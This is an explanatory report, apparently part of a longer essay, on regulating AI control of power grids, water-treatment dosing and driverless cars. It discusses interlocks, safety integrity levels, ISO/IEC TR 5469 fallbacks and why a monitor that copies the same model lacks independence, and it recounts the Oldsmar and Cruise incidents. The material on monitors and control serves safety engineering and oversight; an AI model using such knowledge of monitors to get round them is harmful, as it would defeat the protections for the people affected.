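Language-model agents usually operate the engineer's software rather than the equipment itself. In *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations* (2025), Jia, Cui and Hug gave a group of cooperating agents tasks in two simulation packages. The agents looked up documentation, wrote and ran code, and used the error messages to correct their mistakes. They completed about 93% of the tasks in one package and 97% in the other. General-purpose models without this support completed about 28% of the standard tasks and none of the complex ones.

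The models have improved greatly since that experiment, but the gap shows how much the surrounding tools contribute. Even an agent that succeeds at 97% of tasks will complete twenty in a row without a mistake only about 54% of the time, if its errors are independent. An engineer in a planning office can rerun a failed simulation, but a wrong switching order on a live grid may trip a line before anyone sees the error.

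*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to operating a grid. Its agents look for overloaded lines and out-of-range voltages on standard test networks, then propose a sequence of actions to correct them. Conventional software calculates the effect of each action on a separate copy of the simulated network and can undo any step that makes matters worse. This is sensible because the language model doesn't have to get the physics right by itself.

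There is no common way to report the results. The percentage of tasks an agent completes doesn't show how often it broke a limit while completing them. Suppose one agent solves 95 of 100 problems and causes an overload in three of the other five, while a second solves 80 and hands the remaining 20 to an operator without taking any action. The first has the higher success rate, but most control room operators would prefer the second.

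Al-Refai and colleagues found no standardised evaluation of trustworthiness in power systems or the three other fields they surveyed. They also found weak guarantees of safety in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, little use of mathematical verification or monitoring during operation, and inadequate human oversight. They want developers to report measures such as adherence to policy and drift from the assigned goal directly, rather than infer them from task success. Until developers report these measures for grid agents, a regulator has no violation rate on which to base a licence.

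### What AI may do in control rooms today

The documented uses of AI in grid control rooms mostly provide information to people. Great Britain's system operator uses machine learning to forecast solar output. California's began a pilot in 2025 of Genie, software that uses generative AI to read and summarise power plants' outage reports, according to MIT Technology Review. Its developers hope to give it more independent functions later.

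From 2019, State Grid's control centre in Jiangsu province, China, hosted a more ambitious prototype, which had learned voltage control by reinforcement learning and exchanged data with the centre's management system every five minutes. Its developers' published evidence consists mainly of tests on recorded snapshots of the real grid. These are much better than tests on an invented network, but they don't show the prototype running the grid unaided.

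For decades, conventional software has adjusted generators every few seconds without an operator approving each change. The new question is whether an AI system may take over decisions that now need an operator's judgement, such as which line to switch or which district to cut off.

Dependence can grow even where the system only advises. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of the risk in a "growing dependency", as Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports. Operators who stop making their own forecasts have less to compare the machine's with. (The section on the allied cyber agencies' guidance covers the research on how well people supervise automation.)

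### Standards written for human operators

NERC's standards became binding after the 2003 blackout, and several are written for a grid run by people. PER-003 requires organisations that operate or coordinate the transmission grid to staff their real-time positions with operators who hold a valid NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep through continuing training. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an "individual" at a control centre. CIP-004 requires background checks and security training for people with access to critical control systems.

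The standards contain much less about software that does the same work. For example, an agent might detect an overload and order a power station to cut its output by 200 MW.

NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. When one person gives another such an instruction by voice, standard COM-002 generally requires the recipient to repeat it and the sender to confirm that the repetition is right. It is unclear whether an agent's order counts as an operating instruction. If it does, somebody has to decide what replaces the repetition. Otherwise, the order is sent without an important check, even though an agent is less predictable than a human operator.

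A utility that uses AI must still meet these standards. But a certified operator nominally in charge of an agent that issues forty orders an hour can't examine each one, and certification doesn't test whether the operator can recognise a faulty agent.

CIP-010 requires utilities to record and authorise changes to the software on important control systems, but it was written with ordinary programs in mind and doesn't mention a model's learned parameters. If a grid agent retrained every day, as the cooling agent in Luo and colleagues' trials did, the utility might need 365 authorisations a year or none, depending on how an auditor read the standard.

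NERC has been fairly positive about AI as an aid. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US energy department after a 2023 presidential order, focus on how AI could support reliability as the grid changes. NERC has also joined SAFERai.power, the project behind EPRI's voluntary risk framework, and its chief executive said at the launch that understanding both the benefits and the risks would be critical. Neither step establishes what authority a utility may give an agent.

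A columnist on Energy Central argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, and that NERC should never rewrite CIP-004 to treat agents like vetted employees, because nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure that a corrected fault won't return in a slightly different form.

The premise about auditing is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself justify treating agents differently, because nobody can definitively audit a human operator either. The better reason is that agents can share faults. A hundred utilities using the same model could make the same mistake on the same hot afternoon, whereas a tired operator makes a mistake in only one control room. Cornell Policy Review's *Unified by Design* adds that a single stolen credential could let an attacker cause "cascading machine-speed disruptions" through poorly governed agents.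 Neither danger rules out an agent that can choose only from a short list of checked actions.

T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI* draws the line in roughly that place, with five levels of autonomy.

| Level | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything | Manual operation |
| 1 | AI advises, people act | Detecting anomalies, sorting alarms |
| 2 | AI prepares an action, a person approves it | Switching plans, sending out repair crews |
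| 3 | AI acts, a person can override it | Pre-approved cases of isolating a fault and restoring supply around it |
| 4 | AI acts with full autonomy | Not allowed on anything connected to the bulk grid |

The author also recommends that utilities log every proposal, the operator's decision and confirmation that the action took place. Those logs would supply much of the evidence needed for staged expansion. The scheme is one author's recommendation, and no regulator has adopted it.

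Defence against cyber attacks may be the first use to put the prohibition under pressure. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, point out that current rules place humans at the centre of decisions, while attacks on energy systems may call for a response faster than any human can decide. An agent that isolates a hacked substation within a second also changes the grid, so a utility that buys one for security could end up with an autonomous grid controller.

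### AAIGF-E: 111 controls for AI on the grid

The most detailed attempt to fill the gaps in NERC's standards is the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), by Suhail Ahmad Rana, an independent researcher. Rana argues in *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure* that no mandatory standard covers the integrity of AI models, deliberate attacks on them, drift detection, or the influence of their output on operators. The framework would add controls for these to NERC's cybersecurity standards without replacing any existing standard.

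Rana's *Research led AI governance for critical infrastructure* describes a framework of 111 controls in 11 areas of risk, organised by seven phases of an AI system's life: govern, design, implement, assure, monitor, respond and recover. The framework covers AI systems that forecast demand, coordinate small generators and batteries, assess what would happen if equipment failed, and support operators' decisions.

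A utility could apply the phases to a forecasting model, though the details here are illustrative and not Rana's wording. In the *govern* phase, the utility names the manager who is responsible for the model. During *design* and *implement*, engineers decide which data the model may use and restrict who can alter it. To *assure* it, they test it on past heatwaves. They then *monitor* its error each day, *respond* by withdrawing it if the error passes a set limit, and *recover* by returning to the previous forecasting method until someone finds the fault.

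This fits the electricity sector well because utilities already keep compliance records, and Rana has mapped the controls to standards their staff know. Considering influence on operators is also valuable, because a wrong forecast from a model with no authority to act can still lead a certified operator to keep too little generation in reserve. A rule that restricts only direct control would not cover this.

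There is little evidence that the framework works. Rana published it as a preprint in April 2026 and followed it in May with a comparison that identifies gaps in NERC's cybersecurity standards. Only use in a utility can show whether the proposed rules catch faults, and Rana offers pilot assessments in his descriptions of the framework but reports no results from one. He also offers consulting on the subject, so an independent trial would be more useful than further comparisons with existing standards. Such a trial could plant faults in a model, such as corrupted weather data, and compare how soon teams with and without the controls noticed them.

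Other efforts are less specific or less binding. EPRI's *Trusted AI for the electric sector needs an operational risk layer* describes the SAFERai.power tools as something utilities need before they deploy AI in their work, but the effort is voluntary. More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including the grid operators PJM and MISO, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has consulted on good-practice guidance in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*.

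Iran's state power company, Tavanir, has gone further on paper by issuing mandatory rules for the design, use and supervision of every AI system in the company and its subsidiaries, the news agency ILNA reports. The rules' stated aims mostly concern data ownership, confidentiality and access. This shows that a central owner can impose binding rules quickly, but rules on data don't establish that an AI system is safe to operate a grid.

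### The bill for a small utility

Rana gives no price for the 111 controls, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose each takes 15 hours of staff time a year at $100 an hour. The total is

111 × 15 × $100 = $166,500.

For a utility with 10,000 customers, that is $16.65 per customer per year. A utility with a million customers could spend ten times as much and pay only $1.67 per customer. Staff time may be a tighter limit than money. Power Magazine reports that many smaller utilities have limited security budgets and struggle to find skilled cybersecurity staff. The 1,665 hours in this example would take up most of one employee's working year, possibly that of the employee who should be installing security updates.

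If the utility uses AI only to forecast demand and an engineer reviews each forecast, perhaps 20 of the controls would matter, which would cut the cost to $30,000. This saving is the argument for basing tiers on what a system can do. Suppliers could also prepare much of the evidence once for all their customers, and EPRI's planned templates could make that easier. The utility would still have to test the model on its own network.

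Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) gives small utilities another reason to be careful about buying AI. It cites data from several industries in which 95% of organisations reported little or no measurable return on their AI investments, and attributes most failures to a poor match between business needs and the organisation's capabilities. The figure is not specific to utilities. But if a project saves little, even $30,000 spent on governance may exceed the project's value, and it is then more sensible to drop the project than to run it without the controls.

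### The harm done by slow dispatch

Supporters of the operation-first view can answer that people also cause blackouts. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators failed to act for most of two hours. On 8 September 2011, a technician's switching error in Arizona started a cascade that cut power to about 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico within 11 minutes. The official inquiry found that operators couldn't see enough of their neighbours' networks to recognise the danger. Eleven minutes is long enough in principle for a person to approve an action, but it was too short for operators who first had to work out what was happening.

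Grids also waste clean energy. California's grid operator curtailed 3.4 million MWh of wind and solar power in 2024, 29% more than in 2023, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Better switching would have saved 170,000 MWh if it had prevented 5% of that curtailment, but the 5% is an assumption, and the true share could be much lower. Most curtailment happens because lines are full or solar output exceeds demand, and faster dispatch can't add transmission capacity or demand. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of California's curtailment results from slow human decisions.

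A shortage of supply also limits the argument. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's chief executive told Congress that many measures of grid operation show strong trends, but the risk to reliability keeps rising because demand is growing faster than supply. Faster control can't replace missing plants, though it can make better use of existing ones.

Responding faster also doesn't always require AI. Relays that cut a set amount of demand when the voltage collapses could have responded in time around Cleveland in 2003, using a rule that engineers had tested beforehand. In Britain, control-room engineers often chose a few large power stations over small batteries, partly because sending many separate instructions took too long. In December 2023 the system operator introduced software that prepares hundreds of instructions for an engineer to send at once. This removed much of the delay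 while keeping a person involved.

Where an AI agent does find better actions than such tools, a control room can measure the effects of human approval before deciding to remove it. The agent prepares switching plans, conventional software checks them against N-1, and operators approve or reject them. The control room can then use its log to count how often an approval came too late to be useful and how often a rejection prevented a mistake. A type of action is a good candidate for Level 3 if approvals are regularly late and rejections are almost never right. If operators approve most plans within a minute and catch a serious error every few weeks, the approval step is worth keeping.

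## Chemical dosing at water utilities

Mistakes in water treatment take longer to cause harm than mistakes on an electricity grid. A wrong chemical dose can take a day or more to reach the first customer, so there is usually time to correct it if someone notices. But because people drink the water, an unnoticed mistake can injure thousands.

### How a plant doses a chemical

Treatment plants add chemicals to make dirt clump together, kill microbes and adjust acidity. Take a hypothetical plant that treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour and adds sodium hydroxide, or lye, to make the water less acidic. Its operators want a pH of 8.0. (On the pH scale, 7 is neutral and higher numbers mean less acid.) The usual dose is 20 grams per cubic metre. A meter measures the flow of water, and the controller sets the dosing pump's output:

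lye per hour = water flow × dose = 500 m³ × 20 g/m³ = 10 kg.

If the flow doubles, the pump delivers twice as much chemical. The water's chemistry also varies, so a probe downstream measures the pH, and the controller adjusts the dose to return it to the set point.

The probe has to be downstream because the lye needs time to mix. If the pipe and mixing tank before the probe hold 100 cubic metres, water flowing at 500 cubic metres an hour takes 12 minutes to reach it. A controller that corrected the dose every minute would make twelve corrections before the probe measured the effect of the first, and would overshoot badly. Engineers therefore make the controller respond slowly.

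An alarm might warn the operator at pH 8.8 and stop the pump at 9.2. By then, up to 100 cubic metres of overdosed water is in the pipe, so the plant also needs a way to hold or divert it.

Whether it is safe to stop a dosing pump depends on the chemical. If the lye pump stops, the water is too acidic for a while, but most people could drink it without harm. Microbes may survive if the chlorine pump stops, so the plant then has to start a standby pump or stop supplying water.

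### What AI control has achieved

When a storm muddies a river, operators traditionally choose the dose of coagulant, the chemical that clumps dirt together, by stirring different doses into samples of the water and seeing which sample clears best. This jar test can take an hour. A model trained on past results can suggest a dose at once, and may reduce the extra coagulant that operators add to be safe.

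There is less evidence from working plants for AI control of dosing than for AI control of cooling. Much of the research on dosing covers only prediction. University of Alberta researchers, for example, applied reinforcement learning to data from a working drinking-water plant, but their programs forecast sensor readings and issued no commands. They described such forecasts as a critical step towards automating treatment.

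Operators have gone further with aeration, in which blowers supply oxygen to the bacteria that clean wastewater. Xylem, a supplier, claims that its neural-network software cut aeration energy use by about 30% at a plant in Cuxhaven, Germany. Such software typically adjusts an oxygen set point while staff watch, a human-on-the-loop arrangement. Because the figure comes from a supplier, it deserves more caution than the alternate-day trials by Luo and colleagues. Saving energy on aeration is also little evidence for letting an agent dose drinking water.

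Human approval is also less of a burden here than it was in Google's data centres. A coagulant dose may need changing only a few times a day, and the operator can check the model's suggestion independently with a jar test. The operation-first view is stronger at a small plant with nobody on site at night, where the alternative to an agent may be leaving the dose unchanged until morning.

### Oldsmar, February 2021

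At about 8 a.m. on 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, noticed that someone had logged in to the system remotely. The operator wasn't concerned because supervisors regularly logged in that way. At 1:30 p.m. the operator saw a remote user open the controls for sodium hydroxide and raise the level. The operator immediately reversed the change, according to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant* (2021). The sheriff said the level had gone from about 100 parts per million to 11,100 (Pereira, *Florida city's water treatment system hacked by 'intruder,' investigators say*, 2021).

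There were other barriers besides the operator. FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago could have been employee error* quotes the sheriff as saying that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply system. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, told reporters that the system also had pH alarms throughout (KPBS, 2021).

The size of the equipment was probably another barrier. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) gives the plant's capacity as 2 million gallons a day, or about 315 cubic metres an hour. At full flow, a dose of 11,100 parts per million would need about 3.5 tonnes of lye an hour, compared with 32 kg at the normal setting. Few dosing pumps could deliver 111 times their usual output, though a pump running at full speed could still overdose the water.

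Two years later, Braithwaite called the incident a "non-event" that staff had resolved in two minutes. He said an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then reported the error, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). In CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, the FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the incident. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, had suggested early on that someone might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the zeros already in the box. Typing 111 in front of two leftover zeros gives 11,100. The sheriff's office told CyberScoop that its case was still open, so the cause remains unproven.

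Whichever account is right, a plant has to be designed to stop a dangerous command from any source, because an intruder, a typing mistake and a faulty AI agent could all send the pump the same command. In Oldsmar the software accepted a set point 111 times the normal one, which a fixed operating limit would have blocked. The correction depended on someone watching the screen. The 8 a.m. login shows how weak that protection can be, since people rarely investigate an event that happens every day. An agent that adjusted the dose all day would make set point changes routine too.

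### Interlocks and safety integrity levels

An *interlock* is a device that blocks or stops an action when conditions are unsafe. At the hypothetical plant, a second pH probe could feed a simple relay that cuts the dosing pump's power at pH 9.2. This interlock is an independent safety function if it shares no probe, controller or network connection with the normal control system.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to industrial processes. Both grade safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average chance that the function fails when needed. The last column assumes one dangerous command a year and complete independence.

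| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Harm expected once in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain, from the probe to the relay that cuts the power. A SIL 2 relay connected to a poorly maintained probe does not make a SIL 2 interlock. The standards also require evidence that the designers guarded against their own mistakes, because failure rates do not measure those.

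Regular testing matters because a broken interlock can go unnoticed until someone needs it. For a simple interlock,

chance of failing when needed ≈ hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2.

The formula divides by 2 because a failure occurs, on average, halfway between two tests. With 0.01 hidden failures a year and a yearly test, the chance is 0.5%, which is within SIL 2. If a short-staffed utility tests only every four years, the chance rises to 2%, and the same equipment falls to SIL 1.

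### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent issues one dangerous command a year and the interlock fails 0.5% of the times it is needed. If the two kinds of failure are independent, harm would occur on average once in 200 years.

Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous commands come with a fault that also disables the interlock. For instance, both systems might rely on one pH probe that reads too low, so the agent adds lye while the interlock sees nothing wrong. With *s* as the share of such commands and *p* as the interlock's chance of failing by itself,

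harm per year = dangerous commands per year × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*).

This gives 1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005) = 0.05475, or about once in 18 years.

| Situation | Harm expected about once in |
|---|---|
| Fully independent interlock | 200 years |
| 5% of dangerous commands come with a shared fault | 18 years |
| 5% shared, and the agent issues 10% fewer dangerous commands | 20 years |
| 5% shared, and the interlock never fails by itself | 20 years |
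| 1% shared | 67 years |

Independence therefore matters more than small gains in the agent's accuracy. To get back to 200 years without removing the shared fault, the agent would have to issue 91% fewer dangerous commands, or about one every 11 years. AI is improving fast enough that this may be achievable, but by the rule of thumb used for data centres, proving it would take about 33 years of operation without a dangerous command, summed over all sites. By contrast, an engineer can check in an afternoon whether two devices share a probe.

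The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with other US agencies, reports that intruders altered the programs inside industrial controllers. Their changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to operators. If a plant's interlock is only code in the controller that also runs the pump, one intrusion can compromise both the pump's controls and the interlock. An agent with permission to edit that controller's program could do the same by mistake.

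### Non-AI protection around AI control

Of the two international documents from 2024 that Sharma and Pursiainen cite, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers this problem directly. As a technical report, it offers information and examples but sets no binding requirements. India has adopted the same text as a national standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards published under the same title (2024).

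TR 5469 gives an example of how to classify AI by its place in the plant:

| Usage level | Place of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Inside the safety system |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside it, and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

A second scale classifies the technology by how well engineers can verify it. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods for Class III were known in 2024. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

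The scheme provides a way to use a Class III model only at level D. This is also the only level at which a model may keep learning during operation, as the cooling agent in Luo and colleagues' trials did. A utility can therefore use a model that nobody fully understands, provided that the model cannot affect the safety function.

A dosing agent would probably start at level C. TR 5469 illustrates this level with an AI technique that changes how often a plant needs its safety system, and each dangerous command from the agent would add to those occasions. To argue for level D, the utility would need strict separation and firm control of the agent's behaviour.

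TR 5469 describes protecting a plant from a faulty model with a non-AI fallback, operating limits and several models that vote. The monitor that triggers the fallback may itself use AI, but engineers then have to justify its independence, which would be difficult if the monitor were another copy of the same language model. TR 5469 also warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI merely imitates the limiter and provides no benefit.

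Its advice on delayed effects is especially relevant to dosing. Protection has to act while the plant can still reach a safe state. An interlock that trips at pH 9.2 acts up to 12 minutes late. A better design would add a second device that compares the pump's output with the water flow and cuts power to the pump within seconds if the dose exceeds, say, 30 grams per cubic metre. That device would also work when the pH probe is faulty.

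### The EPA's 2023 memorandum

The United States has already had a dispute over binding rules for water-plant computers. On 3 March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a memorandum about *sanitary surveys*, the inspections that states carry out at water systems every three years. The memorandum required states to evaluate whether the cybersecurity of any operational technology a system used was adequate. If a state found a significant deficiency, it had to make the utility address it, as ASDWA's *EPA Releases Interpretative Memorandum Addressing Cybersecurity in Sanitary Surveys* (2023) explains. The memorandum covered cybersecurity in general, not AI specifically.

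The EPA argued that attacks were increasing, that water systems were vulnerable and that contaminated water threatened public health. It also argued that existing regulations required these evaluations. CyberScoop reported that Radhika Fox, the EPA official in charge of water, referred to Oldsmar when she announced the policy. That same month, Braithwaite told a conference that there had been no attack at Oldsmar.

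In April, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked a federal appeals court to set the memorandum aside, arguing that it unlawfully imposed new duties on states and utilities (Regulatory Oversight, *EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations*, 2023). Iowa's attorney general said the memorandum would raise water bills and hurt small towns (ASDWA, *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals*, 2023).

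Two associations joined the case. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) said it supported stronger cybersecurity but considered sanitary surveys the wrong tool. The National Rural Water Association warned of costly and unnecessary consequences for small systems. The National Association of Clean Water Agencies (NACWA) also opposed the policy, calling it ineffective and burdensome in *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023).

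The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it on 11 October, seven months after issuing it. Fox (2023) gave the litigation as the reason in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*.

The states had a reasonable legal complaint, because the EPA had reinterpreted an old regulation and so avoided the public process that a new rule normally requires. The objection to sanitary surveys was also plausible, since an inspector who understands filters and pumps may know little about computer networks. But both objections were to the EPA's method, and blocking it did not fix the weakness. Supporters of the rules-first view can learn from this that a quick rule with an uncertain legal basis may protect nobody.

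### The position in 2026

The EPA has not revived the memorandum. Federal law requires drinking-water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, prepare an emergency plan and certify both to the EPA. Smaller systems may do this voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). They make up 81% of the nearly 49,500 systems that supply homes all year but serve only 7% of the people.

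Many water utilities are not meeting even their existing duties. The EPA said in 2024 that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In July 2026, attackers struck more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, and some had to issue boil-water notices or operate by hand, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers reached controllers directly exposed to the internet. The 2023 evaluations might have found some of these controllers, but nobody can show that the utilities would have secured them in time.

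The attacks have made proposals for binding rules more urgent. The AWWA (2026) wants national minimum requirements that take account of a system's size. It supports a bill to create an independent body that would write them under EPA oversight, much as NERC writes standards for the grid. A Senate committee has approved a water bill with money for cybersecurity and training, but the full Senate had not passed it as of July. A separate bill would require assessments to identify significant cybersecurity risks (Senator Schiff's office, *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act*, 2026).

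New York has set its own cybersecurity rules for drinking-water systems. Those serving more than 3,300 people must review their vulnerabilities every year and report incidents within 24 hours. Those serving more than 50,000 must also monitor their networks and name a qualified person to run the security programme, according to Mondaq's *New York’s New Water Systems And Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations*. The rules are mainly about intruders, so a utility could probably satisfy them and still give a poorly tested agent control of its dosing pumps.

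### Rules for a utility with two operators

A town with two water operators can't complete a long list of controls, and requiring one may produce only paperwork. For such a utility, "rules first" could mean a short rule about equipment: no AI agent may change a chemical dose without approval unless a separate device can stop a dangerous dose and someone has tested that device within the past year.

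The cost would be modest. Suppose the device costs $20,000, lasts ten years and needs a $1,000 test each year, which makes $3,000 a year. If the town spends $30,000 a year on chemicals and an agent saves 10%, the saving is also $3,000. After paying for the agent itself, the town would lose money, so the rule would block nothing of much value. A city with thirty times the chemical bill would save $90,000 and could easily afford the protection, even if it needed several devices. (These figures are invented too.)

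The device may be worth buying even without an agent, because it also protects against typing mistakes and intruders. This partly answers the operation-first objection, since the money isn't wasted if AI dosing disappoints or the feared failures never occur.

Water inspectors could also check compliance with such a rule more easily than with the one in the 2023 memorandum. Many of them lack the expertise to judge a network's security, but they could watch an operator put a probe into a test solution and see whether the pump stops. A regulator would still need clear legal authority to impose the rule.

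Small utilities would need help with installation and testing. In 2025 the EPA found cybersecurity weaknesses at 277 water systems and worked with them on fixes (Water Online, *EPA Actions Help Safeguard Water Systems From Cyberattacks*, 2026), but the US has tens of thousands of systems. A new group is offering free cybersecurity help to utilities in 26 states (Geller, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, 2026). The AWWA also wants Congress to expand a programme of "circuit riders", specialists who travel between rural utilities, to include cybersecurity. With the right training, these specialists could also test interlocks.

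A utility that does not yet have a tested interlock can still use AI as an adviser. An operator who approves three dose changes a day spends only a few minutes on them, and can run a jar test whenever a recommendation looks odd. Nights are harder because nobody is there to approve changes. The utility could let the agent make small changes within a range that operators have already used safely, and have it call the on-duty operator for anything larger.

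## Driverless cars

A driverless car can't wait for a person to approve each action, as a dosing pump can, and the people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Regulators therefore approve a company's cars in advance, for particular streets, hours and weather.

### Staged permits in California

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. The DMV's current approval stages come from rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026, summarised in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The passenger rules are in the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

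| Stage | Evidence for the DMV | Passengers, under the CPUC |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 miles in this stage | Free rides only |
| Testing without a driver | Another 50,000 miles | Free rides only, with a passenger safety plan |
| Commercial service | Both sets of miles, then continuing reports on collisions, system failures and stranded cars | Paid rides, once the DMV has issued a deployment permit |

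Only the commercial programmes allow strangers to share a ride, according to Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022).

The company must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. It has to show that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define this term. The vagueness lets the DMV respond to faults that nobody foresaw, but a company can't be sure in advance what evidence will be enough.

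In April 2018, the CPUC (2018) proposed a decision that would have let a test car carry passengers only after 90 days on the road with a driver. Driverless cars would also have needed a remote operator.

Permits can also limit where and when the cars run. In June 2022, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), to charge for driverless rides on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August 2023, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved a wider service. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Regulators were by then scaling the service back as well as expanding it in stages, but a much worse collision followed in October.

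### Nine seconds on 5th Street

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street against the pedestrian signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car started braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's driving failure came after the second impact. Exponent found that the car might have been unable to avoid that impact even if it had reacted to the first, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it either.

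| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detected a collision but placed her at the car's side |
| 1.78 | The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | It moved off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel-speed readings disagreed, and the software ordered an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

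Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg. The software therefore miscalculated her position and classified a frontal collision as a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map prevented the software from treating the spot as a place to stop.

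Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have stayed put. Cruise's remote staff were connected to the car during the collision, but the mistake lasted seven seconds and they gave no input until the car had finally stopped. A person who monitors a system and can intervene offers little protection against a mistake this short.

Pulling over normally makes sense after a minor bump because it clears the lane, but here it depended on an uncertain estimate of where a person was. A fixed operating limit could have worked despite the wrong estimate. For example, it could keep the car still after it touches anything other than another vehicle until someone has checked underneath. The drawback is that more cars would stand in traffic after harmless bumps. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and wrote an update that would have kept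 the car stationary in this collision.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had received information about the dragging. Senior staff were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. The team planned to play a 45-second video at that day's meetings with officials without explaining what it showed.

| Agency | On 3 October | Full account |
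|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The video failed at the crucial part, and nobody mentioned the dragging | Video that afternoon, written description on 3 November |
| DMV | Nobody mentioned the dragging. Most Cruise staff present recalled playing the full video, but the DMV says that the footage ended at the first stop | The DMV says that it first learned of the dragging from another agency |
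| CPUC | A Cruise employee phoned and left out the dragging. He says he offered the video, which the CPUC's analyst denies | Video on 19 October, with written answers that still left out the dragging |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | The full video played properly, and officials asked why the car had moved again | Same day |

Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written report to NHTSA on 3 October, although the agency asks on the form for details of what happened after a crash. A week later, a paralegal prepared the follow-up report, which stated that there was nothing new. No lawyer appears to have read it before Cruise filed it. Cruise corrected the account only in its third report, after GM had pressed it to do so.

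The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited the car's behaviour after the collision and the company's omission, which had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise's driverless cars had operated with the same fault for the three weeks before the suspension.

The two failures call for different remedies. Better collision software would have spared the woman some of her injuries, but the regulator would still have depended on the company's account. Honest reporting afterwards could have led to restrictions on the other cars within a day or two. A regulator overseeing a staged expansion therefore needs a way to get the evidence from each step without relying on the company to volunteer it. For example, the car could automatically send the regulator its full recording after any injury.

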